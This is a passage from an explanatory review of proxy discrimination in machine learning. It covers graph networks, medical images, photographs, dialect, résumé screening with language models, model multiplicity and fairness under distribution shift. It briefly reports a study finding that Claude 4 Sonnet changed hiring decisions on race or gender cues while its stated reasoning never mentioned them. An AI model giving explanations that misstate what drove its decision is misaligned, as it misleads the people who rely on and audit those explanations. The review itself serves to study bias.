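| Cleaned | Less segregated | 0.04 | 0.13 |
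| Cleaned | More segregated | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Biased | Less segregated | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Biased | More segregated | 0.73 | 0.28 |

Biased features raised the predictions' dependence on the groups far more than the segregated graph did. Song and Palanisamy conclude that the graph plays a complementary role. Even with cleaned features, the predictions depended on the groups three or four times as strongly as the features themselves did. Propagation may not be the only reason, because training can also pick out whichever part of the features is most informative about the groups.

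### Correcting the propagation itself

If a graph's connections can recreate a proxy, editing the list of input features is not enough. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025) makes this argument and proposes a method that filters the features, then corrects the messages at every layer. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) likewise treats features, graph structure and propagation as separate sources of bias. By 2026 the basic mechanism was standard background, and both *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warn that a network can recover a protected attribute that its inputs leave out.

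One remedy is to change whom the network averages over. Lin and colleagues sample each person's connections so that both groups are equally represented where possible. On the Pokec-z dataset, this cut the parity gap from 8.9 to 0.7 points, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9%. On the NBA dataset, the parity gap hardly changed and accuracy fell by more than four points.

Balancing is difficult when people have few connections outside their group. In both Pokec samples, people average fewer than one such connection, and more than 60% have none. Yang and colleagues therefore train a model to estimate what a person's other-group connections would look like, and add the estimate to that person's features before propagation. They argue that masking, as in FairVGNN, removes useful information along with the proxies. Their results on Pokec-n support this: FairVGNN reduced a GCN's parity gap from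 3.8 to 1.7 points but lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 66.1%, while their method reduced the gap to 0.6 points and raised accuracy slightly, to 69.3%.

*FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) removes the difference between group averages after every round of propagation by shifting each person's representation by the overall average minus their group's average. In the earlier example, this would subtract 0.1 from everyone in group A and add 0.1 to everyone in group B, leaving no difference for the next round to strengthen. Across four datasets, the parity gap shrank by a factor of 5 to 33, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. On Pokec-n, for example, the gap fell from 6.6 to 0.2 points.

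Two groups can have equal averages but different approval rates, so Kariotakis and Konar's bound on the parity gap includes the spread within each group as well as the distance between the averages. The spread drops out of the bound only when the prediction is a simple weighted sum, such as an estimated amount. In that case, their method completely closed the gap between the groups' average predictions.

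The shift depends on each person's group, so the method needs everyone's group label, which lenders often don't have. In *fair GNN-WOD*, Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate the missing labels from the features and the graph. They penalise estimates that depend on the outcome, so that the model doesn't infer someone's group from whether they got a loan. The estimates rely partly on the same homophily that causes the leakage, so they are probably least reliable for people whose connections are mostly outside their own group.

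## Images and text, where the proxies cannot be listed

Images and text lack the named inputs that a developer could list for a graph neural network. A chest X-ray stored at 320 by 320 pixels is a grid of 102,400 brightness values, and none of them means the same thing from one patient to the next. A test like Sharma's, which examines one named feature at a time, is therefore of little use. Developers instead try to hide whatever seems to reveal the group, for example by covering the people in photographs or deleting names and pronouns from text, but this removes only what someone already suspects, as a proxy list does.

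### Race in medical images

Radiologists widely assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition networks to predict self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99. When they tested the networks on a collection not used in training, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across racial groups. Networks could also predict race from mammograms (AUC 0.81) and chest CT scans (up to 0.96).

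Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations in two ways. They predicted race from the suspected cause alone, where a low AUC counts against the explanation. They also predicted race from X-rays with the suspected cause removed, where a high AUC counts against the explanation.

| Suspected cause | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density and age alone | 0.61 |
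| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Several causes together | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Disease | Only X-rays with no disease finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightness of bone and other bright areas capped | 0.94 and 0.96 |

The information wasn't confined to one part of the image either. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment that divided each X-ray into nine squares. Networks trained with one square removed had an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91, and networks trained on a single square had AUCs from 0.60 to 0.88. Alavi's network with eight artificial cues behaved similarly. Blurring the X-rays lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but Banerjee and colleagues expect such heavy blurring to also make the images much less useful for diagnosis.

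Gichoya and colleagues could rule out only the explanations they tested, so their conclusion that the networks were not relying on proxies is too strong. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after they capped the brightness. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which also counts against their conclusion. A smaller training set might explain part of that drop, but disease may matter more than the diagnostic labels suggest.

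Later research has looked at how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the view is a major contributor. Hospitals usually X-ray patients standing up and from behind, but X-ray bedridden patients from the front with a portable machine. If one group has more bedside X-rays, the view becomes a proxy for race. *RadDiff* (2026) also treats such differences as possible confounders, citing work by Lotter that links them to missed diagnoses in some racial groups.

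The view doesn't explain everything. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays to see which changes affected a network's prediction of race. Raising the collarbone made the network less likely to predict that the patient was Black. A panel of experts suspected that the view was responsible, since the collarbone looks higher in bedside X-rays, but in that case raising it should have had the opposite effect.

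Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network picks up race while learning something else. They trained one only to detect disease, froze it, and then trained a new final layer to predict race from its representation. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. They concluded that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues to race and use them in their decisions. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes later work by Glocker and colleagues, in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. Learning to diagnose disease therefore seems to have added little information about race.

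Diagnostic models can still make different errors for different groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. At one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false positive rates by race, meaning they flagged people without a condition more often in one group. At the other, 54 did. When the researchers compared only patients from the same hospital, with the same X-ray view and in the same age band, the difference was still significant in 88 models. No model was significantly better at ranking patients in one racial group than in another, so the researchers attribute the differences to using the same cut-off for everyone. However, the ranking test was not very sensitive, since in a typical model the AUC had to differ by at least 0.07 to count as significant.

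### Gender in photographs

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained models to predict whether the people in photographs had been labelled male or female, while hiding different parts of the picture. These are their results on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes:

| What the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.93 |
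| The person, without the background | 0.93 |
| The background, with the person's shape blacked out | 0.80 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 0.75 |
| The person's silhouette | 0.75 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.71 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| The size and position of the rectangle | 0.58 |
| The average colour of the photograph | 0.58 |

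The average colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues think it reveals gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. The objects include some obvious clues, such as ties and handbags, but removing the most revealing ones still left some information about gender. Ten objects chosen at random from the list of 80 still gave an AUC of 0.58.

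Meister and colleagues stress that such clues are not necessarily harmful, and that a model trained for another task may not use them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that developed FairVGNN, studied models trained for other tasks in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained networks to recognise objects in COCO and activities, such as cooking, in another dataset, imSitu. They then trained one "attacker" model to guess the gender of the person in each picture from the network's predictions, and another to guess it from the correct labels. Random guessing would be right half the time.

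A network's mistakes should hide some of the information about gender, so Wang and colleagues also added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the network. They then repeated the experiment on balanced data, in which each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. The table shows how often the attackers guessed correctly.

| Training data | From correct labels | From labels with random errors | From the network's predictions |
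|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% |

Balancing the data removed most of the gender information from the labels but much less from the predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people can only balance features that have been labelled. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children in many of the cooking pictures. A network could then treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the network would predict cooking more often for women.

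The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though, because the attackers received only yes-or-no labels in one case but the network's numerical scores in the other. A score can show that a picture looks slightly like cooking, which a label can't, so some of the extra information may come from the format.

Hiding the people in the images worked poorly. On the original COCO data, blacking out faces lowered the attacker's success only from 70.5% to 69.5%. Covering each person with a rectangle lowered it to 64.0%, but the network's F1 score for recognising objects fell from 53.8 to 41.8, partly because the rectangles also covered objects. Wang and colleagues got better results by pitting the network against an adversary trained to predict gender.

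Meister and colleagues examined a version of that method that removes pixels from the image itself. They found that 77% of the removed pixels were in the background, and argue that this takes away information needed to recognise objects. But the average person labelled female covers only 18% of the image, and the average person labelled male 13%, so the method may well have removed a larger share of the pixels showing people than of the background pixels.

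### Biographies without names or pronouns

Words are easier to delete than patterns of pixels. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and trained three kinds of model to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They trained each model once on the full text and once on the text without first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

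The deletions narrowed the gap between how often the models recognised men's and women's occupations, and accuracy stayed about the same. This was a much better result than Zhao and colleagues got by removing listed features from the Adult and COMPAS data. But large gaps remained for some occupations, and the models were still generally better at recognising an occupation when the person belonged to the gender more common in it. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

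This pattern could worsen existing imbalances if recruiters used the models to find candidates. With the full text, the simplest model recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the data but 11.6% of those the model found.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much information about gender remained in the edited text. They took equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, and a neural network guessed their gender correctly from the text 68% of the time. Under the formula that links guessing errors to the parity gap, a model using the same text could have a gap of at least 36 percentage points between men and women. Deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible because there are too many.

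The study also contains some of the clearest evidence of substitution. One model assigns each word an attention weight, which determines how much the word counts in the biography's representation. After the deletions, the word "women" had larger weights in every occupation. Some of this increase is automatic, because the weights in each biography add up to 1 and deleting words leaves more weight for the rest.

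A second comparison avoids that problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues gave the same unedited biographies to a model trained on full text and to one trained on edited text. The model trained on edited text put much more weight on "she", even though the word was absent from that text. The word could still affect the model because the model used numerical representations of word meanings learned from a much larger collection of text. A developer who deletes a word from the training data therefore can't assume that the model will ignore it later.

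### Dialect

Removing gendered words leaves a person's writing style intact. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked the models to judge the writers. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two versions had the same meaning. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompts never mentioned race.

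They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These trials are too artificial to show how large the effect would be in a real decision, but they isolate the effect of dialect. Further tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that the models were not just penalising any departure from standard English.

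Hofmann and colleagues examined eight grammatical features, including leaving out "is" and writing "-in" for "-ing", and all of them evoked stereotypes. To remove this proxy, someone would have to rewrite everything the applicant wrote.

Training against open prejudice did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5, unlike its predecessor GPT-3, was trained with human feedback. When the models were asked directly about African Americans, the average rating of the adjectives they gave improved from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average for the adjectives they associated with African American English hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

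Newer models show a similar contrast between names and dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person was hireable. Replacing a typically white name with a typically Black one raised the rate of "yes" answers to that question by 3 percentage points on average. Replacing standard English with African American English lowered it by 31 points, and the rate fell in every model.

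Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for name-based bias because it is easy to test, while leaving less visible forms of bias largely untouched. The size of the contrast needs some caution, since a name changes only one or two words while a dialect changes the whole text, and the dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs of texts. Still, the results show that the same models that penalise African American English can appear to favour Black applicants when tested with names.

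A model can respond to the social status of a dialect as well as to the race of its speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives related to housing. Standard Nigerian English reveals the same nationality and race as Pidgin but has more prestige, and the models treated it favourably in some contexts.

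### Résumés and recent language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for cues to race and gender. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

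Karvonen and Marks then removed the names and added only membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés mentioned Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but neutralising the models' internal representation of race shrank the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

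Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the cue to race or gender changed, yet its reasoning never mentioned either.

Other studies confirm that removing names is not enough to hide ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 nameless versions of 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained predictable in German résumés written by language models, even after researchers anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral.

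There is much less agreement about who benefits. In Singapore, the models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing the names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words but not the work history, education or skills. They found a small but consistent gap in favour of men.

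| Study | Cues | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names or colleges | Whether to interview | Black candidates ahead, and women ahead when names showed gender |
| Törnberg | Names | Whether the person is hireable | Black names 3 points ahead of white names, Arab names 8 points |
| Törnberg | Dialect | Whether the person is hireable | Standard English 31 points ahead |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, hobbies and activities | Direct comparison or score | Chinese and Caucasian men ahead |
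| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Estimated salary | Men 1% to 3% ahead |

These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies asked for different judgements. A model could recommend more women for interview and still estimate lower salaries for them, perhaps because it learned from text that reflects existing pay differences. The country also matters, since Karvonen and Marks compared only Black and white candidates, using American names and colleges.

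Small changes to the prompt can also create or remove a gap. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that asking for an explanation could make bias worse.

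Some reported gaps may come from the test itself. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined 41,717 comparisons in which open models had to choose between two résumés. Under the standard procedure, one group appeared to be selected only 39% as often as another, but the format and order of the answers caused this gap. Letting models declare a tie and presenting each pair in both orders would make such errors easier to detect. Tan and colleagues also scored résumés individually, which avoids order effects, although a longer résumé could still score higher because it contains more.

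## Other models, other populations

Small choices in training can create or remove a gap between groups, just as small changes to a prompt can. This happens because many models usually fit the same data about equally well while using the features differently, which is called model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. A proxy list that works for one of these models may not work for another.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among people. Shuffling breaks the feature's link to the outcome but leaves its overall distribution unchanged. The measure is a ratio:

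$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{error with the feature shuffled}}{\text{error with the feature intact}}.$$

A reliance of 1 means that the model's error stays the same when the feature becomes useless, and a reliance of 2 means that the error doubles.

Suppose a bank predicts repayment from two features, the age of an applicant's oldest account and the average age of all their accounts. The two correlate at 0.9 with each other, and each correlates at 0.76 with repayment. The oldest account correlates at 0.6 with being over 40, but the average age correlates with it at only 0.3. Here are three linear models the bank could use, with everything rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

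| Features used | Squared error | Reliance on oldest account | Reliance on average age | Predictions' correlation with being over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equally | 0.392 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| Oldest account only | 0.422 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Average age only | 0.422 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.30 |

The last two models are equally accurate and only 8% worse than the best one, but the first of the two depends on the protected attribute twice as strongly as the second.

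Fisher and colleagues therefore look at a set of models. They choose a type of model, a benchmark and a tolerance, such as 10% more error than the benchmark. They find the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of that type within the tolerance. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) explains that if the minimum is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature, and if the maximum is low, none of them relies on it much. In the bank's case, the range for the oldest account runs at least from 1.0 to 3.7, so one model's reliance gives little information about another's.

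### Reliance in models of reoffending

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, the commercial risk score the dataset is named after. They could not inspect the score's formula, so they built models that reproduced its ratings for violent reoffending, using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a tolerance of 10%.

| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the benchmark model | Range over all good models |
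|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Every good model depended on the second set of features, but race and sex could be anything from useless to fairly important. Someone who examined only the benchmark would have concluded that race and sex hardly mattered.

These models predict the COMPAS score, so they provide no direct evidence about what predicts reoffending. Conclusions about COMPAS itself also assume that at least one good model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. A model with a reliance of 1.00 on race can still depend on race through other features. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions may be such a proxy.

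Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, studied how reliance on one feature changes with reliance on another across good models. They predicted actual reoffending within two years for 7,214 defendants in the same county. Some good logistic regressions did not rely on race. But along the edge of the set of good models, where models are equally accurate, those that relied less on criminal history relied more on race. Criminal history and age showed no such trade-off. Decision trees showed a similar pattern for race and criminal history, but they relied more on gender than on age, while the logistic regressions relied more on age.

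A developer who put criminal history on a proxy list and penalised it could therefore end up with a model that relies more on race, or on the remaining proxies for race if race is not an input. The effect in these data was modest, since even the logistic regression that relied most on race had a reliance of only about 1.05.

Reducing reliance on a feature that nobody considers a proxy can have side effects too. In another experiment, Dong and Rudin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. They distrusted one survey answer, whether the driver had somewhere urgent to be, and looked for the good model that relied on it least. Reliance on that answer fell from 1.10 to 1.06, and error rose by 3%. The weight on being male rose from 0.18 to 0.49, although reliance on that feature was still only 1.01.

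### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, measured the range of disparities among logistic regressions that predict reoffending from only age and number of prior offences. Each model's error on the training data was within 1% of that of COMPAS. The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus that for white defendants, in percentage points, on data not used for training.

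| Defendants compared | Smallest value among good models | Largest value among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Those who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Those who did not | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

All the good models use the same two inputs, age and prior offences, but some rate Black defendants as riskier on average and others rate white defendants as riskier. These differences come entirely from how each model combines the inputs, so someone reviewing only the inputs could not tell the models apart.

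The same multiplicity gives developers a way to reduce discrimination. Instead of training a model for accuracy and then removing features, they can search the good models for the one with the smallest disparity:

$$\min_f\ |\text{disparity}(f)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{error}(f) \le (1+\delta)\,\text{error}(\text{current model}).$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender can often specify this loss more easily than an acceptable disparity. The search also gives evidence on the legal question of whether a firm could have used a less discriminatory model that performed about as well.

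Lenders' "drop-one" analysis is a crude version of this search. In the bank example, it would find the average-age model, but it could not find most of the models that Coston and colleagues considered, which keep both features and change only their weights.

In the reoffending data, the search could remove the overall difference in average risk, but not the differences among people who reoffended or among those who didn't. Every model in the set rated Black defendants as riskier in both comparisons. The data left out people who remained in jail.

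Lenders don't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which makes it harder to search for fairer models. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9% led to a loan. They estimated default risk from the funded loans, applied the estimates to all applicants, and then searched for a model with a smaller gap between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. This reduced the gap and kept the AUC similar. Testing the models only on funded applicants made the gaps look smaller than they were.

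This is encouraging, but the funding decisions and defaults in the experiment were simulated using the bank's data. The method also assumes that no unrecorded information affected both who got a loan and who repaid. The search can return a random mixture of two models, so two identical applicants could get different scores, which a lender might find hard to defend.

The search also needs group labels or a good substitute for them. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, prove that an estimate of group membership can be a suitable substitute even if it is often wrong about individuals. For demographic parity, the average estimated probability of belonging to group B among the people a model approves should match the group's actual share of those people, for every model the developer might choose.

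Suppose group B makes up 30% of the people one model approves and 50% of those another approves. If the average estimate is 30% in both cases, it is right for the first model but 20 percentage points too low for the second. An estimate that a lender has checked against its logistic regression may therefore not suit a neural network, which can approve combinations of people that no logistic regression would. To measure gaps in error rates, the lender also needs an estimate that suits the outcome being predicted.

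### How the link between a feature and a group changes

A model's parity gap can change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants from two neighbourhoods and approves 30% of those from the north and 60% of those from the south, regardless of group. Group B makes up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south. The bank approves 36% of group B and 54% of group A, a parity gap of 18 points. If people move until group B makes up 60% of applicants in the north and 40% in the south, the gap shrinks to 6 points. If the bank expands into a city where those shares are 95% and 5%, the gap in that city is 27 points.

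Migration and gentrification can weaken or strengthen a proxy, and a new product can create one. If a model lowers the score of anyone with several short-term loans, and a new kind of short-term loan becomes popular mainly among the young, the number of such loans becomes a proxy for age that nobody would have put on the original list.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a gap stays the same. The parity gap does not change if the model's inputs keep the same distribution within each group. The equal opportunity gap does not change if the inputs keep the same distribution among the people in each group whose true outcome is favourable. If more members of group B apply but resemble earlier applicants from that group, neither gap changes. In the neighbourhood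 example, the gap changed because group B's distribution across neighbourhoods changed.

### Different states and different years

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census surveys to test how well fairness carries over from one state to another. They trained decision-tree ensembles to predict whether people in one state earned more than $50,000, then tested the models on the other 49 states. Accuracy and the parity gap between racial groups could each rise or fall in a new state. Setting separate cut-offs for each group closed the gap in the training state, but it could return in another state.

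The accuracy lost by achieving parity also varied, from less than one percentage point in some states to nearly five in others. Gaps in opposite directions in different states can cancel out, so a model with a small national gap may still be unfair in individual states.

The passage of time mattered much less. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a correction for fairness. Four fairly ordinary years are a mild test, but the result counts against the idea that fairness always decays as a model ages. It also means a lender can't rely on falling accuracy as a sign that the gap is growing.

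Results also depend on how the outcome is defined. When Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold on a reconstruction of the Adult data, the gaps between groups and the accuracy lost in closing them both changed substantially. Adult's threshold of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Results on Adult, including those for FairRF and for removing listed proxies, therefore apply to an unusually high threshold.

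### Different hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 US cases to identify skin conditions from photographs and patient information, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data. None of the conditions for fairness to carry over held, because patients in Colombia were somewhat older, the frequency of some skin conditions differed even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed too.

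Their second example comes from one hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, but different groups were disadvantaged. The model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively accurate for that age group in the cardiac units.

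A correction made on one population can be wrong for another. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalise true and false positive rates across age groups in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points, but the gap grew to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the FairSIN team) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods. They tested the models on X-rays from other sites in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They considered a model fair if it missed disease at equal rates across age, race and sex. Several methods closed the gaps in these rates on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance.

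The models that performed best in Boston also tended to perform best elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues compared fairness gaps in Boston with those at other sites for 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute. In eight combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston also clearly tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere. The relationship was weak in three and negative in five, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

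The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly identifies, could fall by up to 24% at outside sites, so hospitals already have reason to test models locally. The Boston results imply that even a model that passes a local accuracy test needs a separate local fairness test.

Yang and colleagues also found that models whose representations revealed less about the protected attributes were often fairer at new sites. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give a possible explanation in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They prove that if training and test data have the same distribution, removing group information either has no effect or loses something useful, because ordinary training would use that information only if it helped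 to predict the outcome.

Information about a patient's group can be removed without making the model less accurate only if it helps in the training data but not where the hospital uses the model. Jones and colleagues distinguish three ways this can arise: a disease may be more common in one group, look different in it, or get different labels from doctors. Any of these can vary between hospitals. For example, a difference caused by biased labelling in Boston may not exist in Hanoi. A real difference in how a disease looks could exist in both, and a model that ignored it would become less accurate.

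### When to test again

Retraining combines both problems because the data and the model change at once. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated loan decisions for 2,000 people based on income and age. At first, income and age were unrelated, and a logistic regression had weights of 9.347 for income and 0.011 for age. The model was accurate and treated people over and under 40 alike. Motta and colleagues then gave older people lower incomes on average and made the approval decisions less favourable to them.

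The original model became less accurate and less fair. Under the simulation's settings, the correlation between income and age went from zero to about −0.49, so income became a proxy for age. Retraining for accuracy moved the weight on age to −3.451, a direct penalty for being older. That result follows from how the researchers changed the decisions, but it illustrates the risk that a firm that automatically retrains its model whenever accuracy falls will also teach the model any new bias in its data.

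Taken together, the evidence supports repeating these tests after the following changes:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same features | Gaps in the new model's predictions |
| New type of model | Gaps in predictions, and any estimates of group membership used to measure them |
| Added or removed feature | Gaps in predictions, and how well all the inputs together reveal the group |
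| New cut-off or definition of the outcome | Gaps in decisions |
| New region, hospital or type of customer | All of these, on local data |
| New product, device or way of recording data | All of these, on data collected since the change |

The first row includes even small changes to training. A new rule for when to stop was enough to considerably change the fairness gaps of graph neural networks.

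Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, so firms also need regular checks. Motta and colleagues describe automatic detectors that compare new data with old and flag differences in their distributions, often without waiting for true outcomes. These can help, but a detector that examines one feature at a time may miss a new proxy. In their simulation, the relationship between income and age changed while the distribution of income stayed the same.

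Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting data early at a new site and running the model there before it affects anyone's care. A lender could do the same by scoring applicants in a new region while still using its existing process to decide. It could measure the parity gap immediately but would have to wait for repayments to measure the equal opportunity gap.

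## Proxy discrimination in deployed systems

Amsterdam ran a trial like this before letting a fraud-detection model affect anyone's welfare application. The trial revealed a bias against people without Dutch citizenship, even though the city had left nationality out of the model and tried to leave out its proxies too. Few organisations test their models so thoroughly or share so much of what they find. Accounts of other systems often come from lawsuits, settlements or unnamed insiders, so the evidence about them varies a great deal:

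| System | Basis for the account | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, for welfare applications | The city's own tests, which journalists analysed | Out of use since 2023 |
| Meta's Special Ad Audiences | Published experiments, and a government lawsuit that Meta settled while denying wrongdoing | Closed to housing adverts since 2022 |
| Earnest's student-loan scorecard | A state's allegations, which Earnest settled while denying them | Earnest may not use the disputed feature |
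| Amazon's recruiting tool | Five people who spoke to Reuters | Abandoned by early 2017 |
| Workday's hiring software | Job seekers' allegations, which Workday denies | Court hearing due on 9 March 2027 |

### Lists that developers applied carefully

Smart Check predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation. Amsterdam hoped it would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and be right more often. A wrong flag can harm applicants, because investigators may demand their bank records, summon them to city hall and visit their homes.

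According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcode. Some of these exclusions came from the feedback of an advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates, although the council opposed the project as a whole.

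The investigative journalists of Lighthouse Reports later examined the model with the city's help. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent it tests to run and received the totals. These are the results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
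| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

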